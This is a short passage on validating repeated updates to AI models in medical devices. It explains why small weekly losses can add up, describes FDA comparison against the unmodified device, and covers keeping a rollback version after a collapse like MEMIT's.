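The combined effect of repeated updates is easy to neglect. If each week's model only has to match last week's, a small loss can pass every time and add up to a large one over a year. The FDA asks manufacturers to compare the modified device with the version that has no modifications, which would expose a slow decline. The hospital also needs to keep the last version that passed so it can restore that version the same day if an update causes a sudden collapse like MEMIT's.
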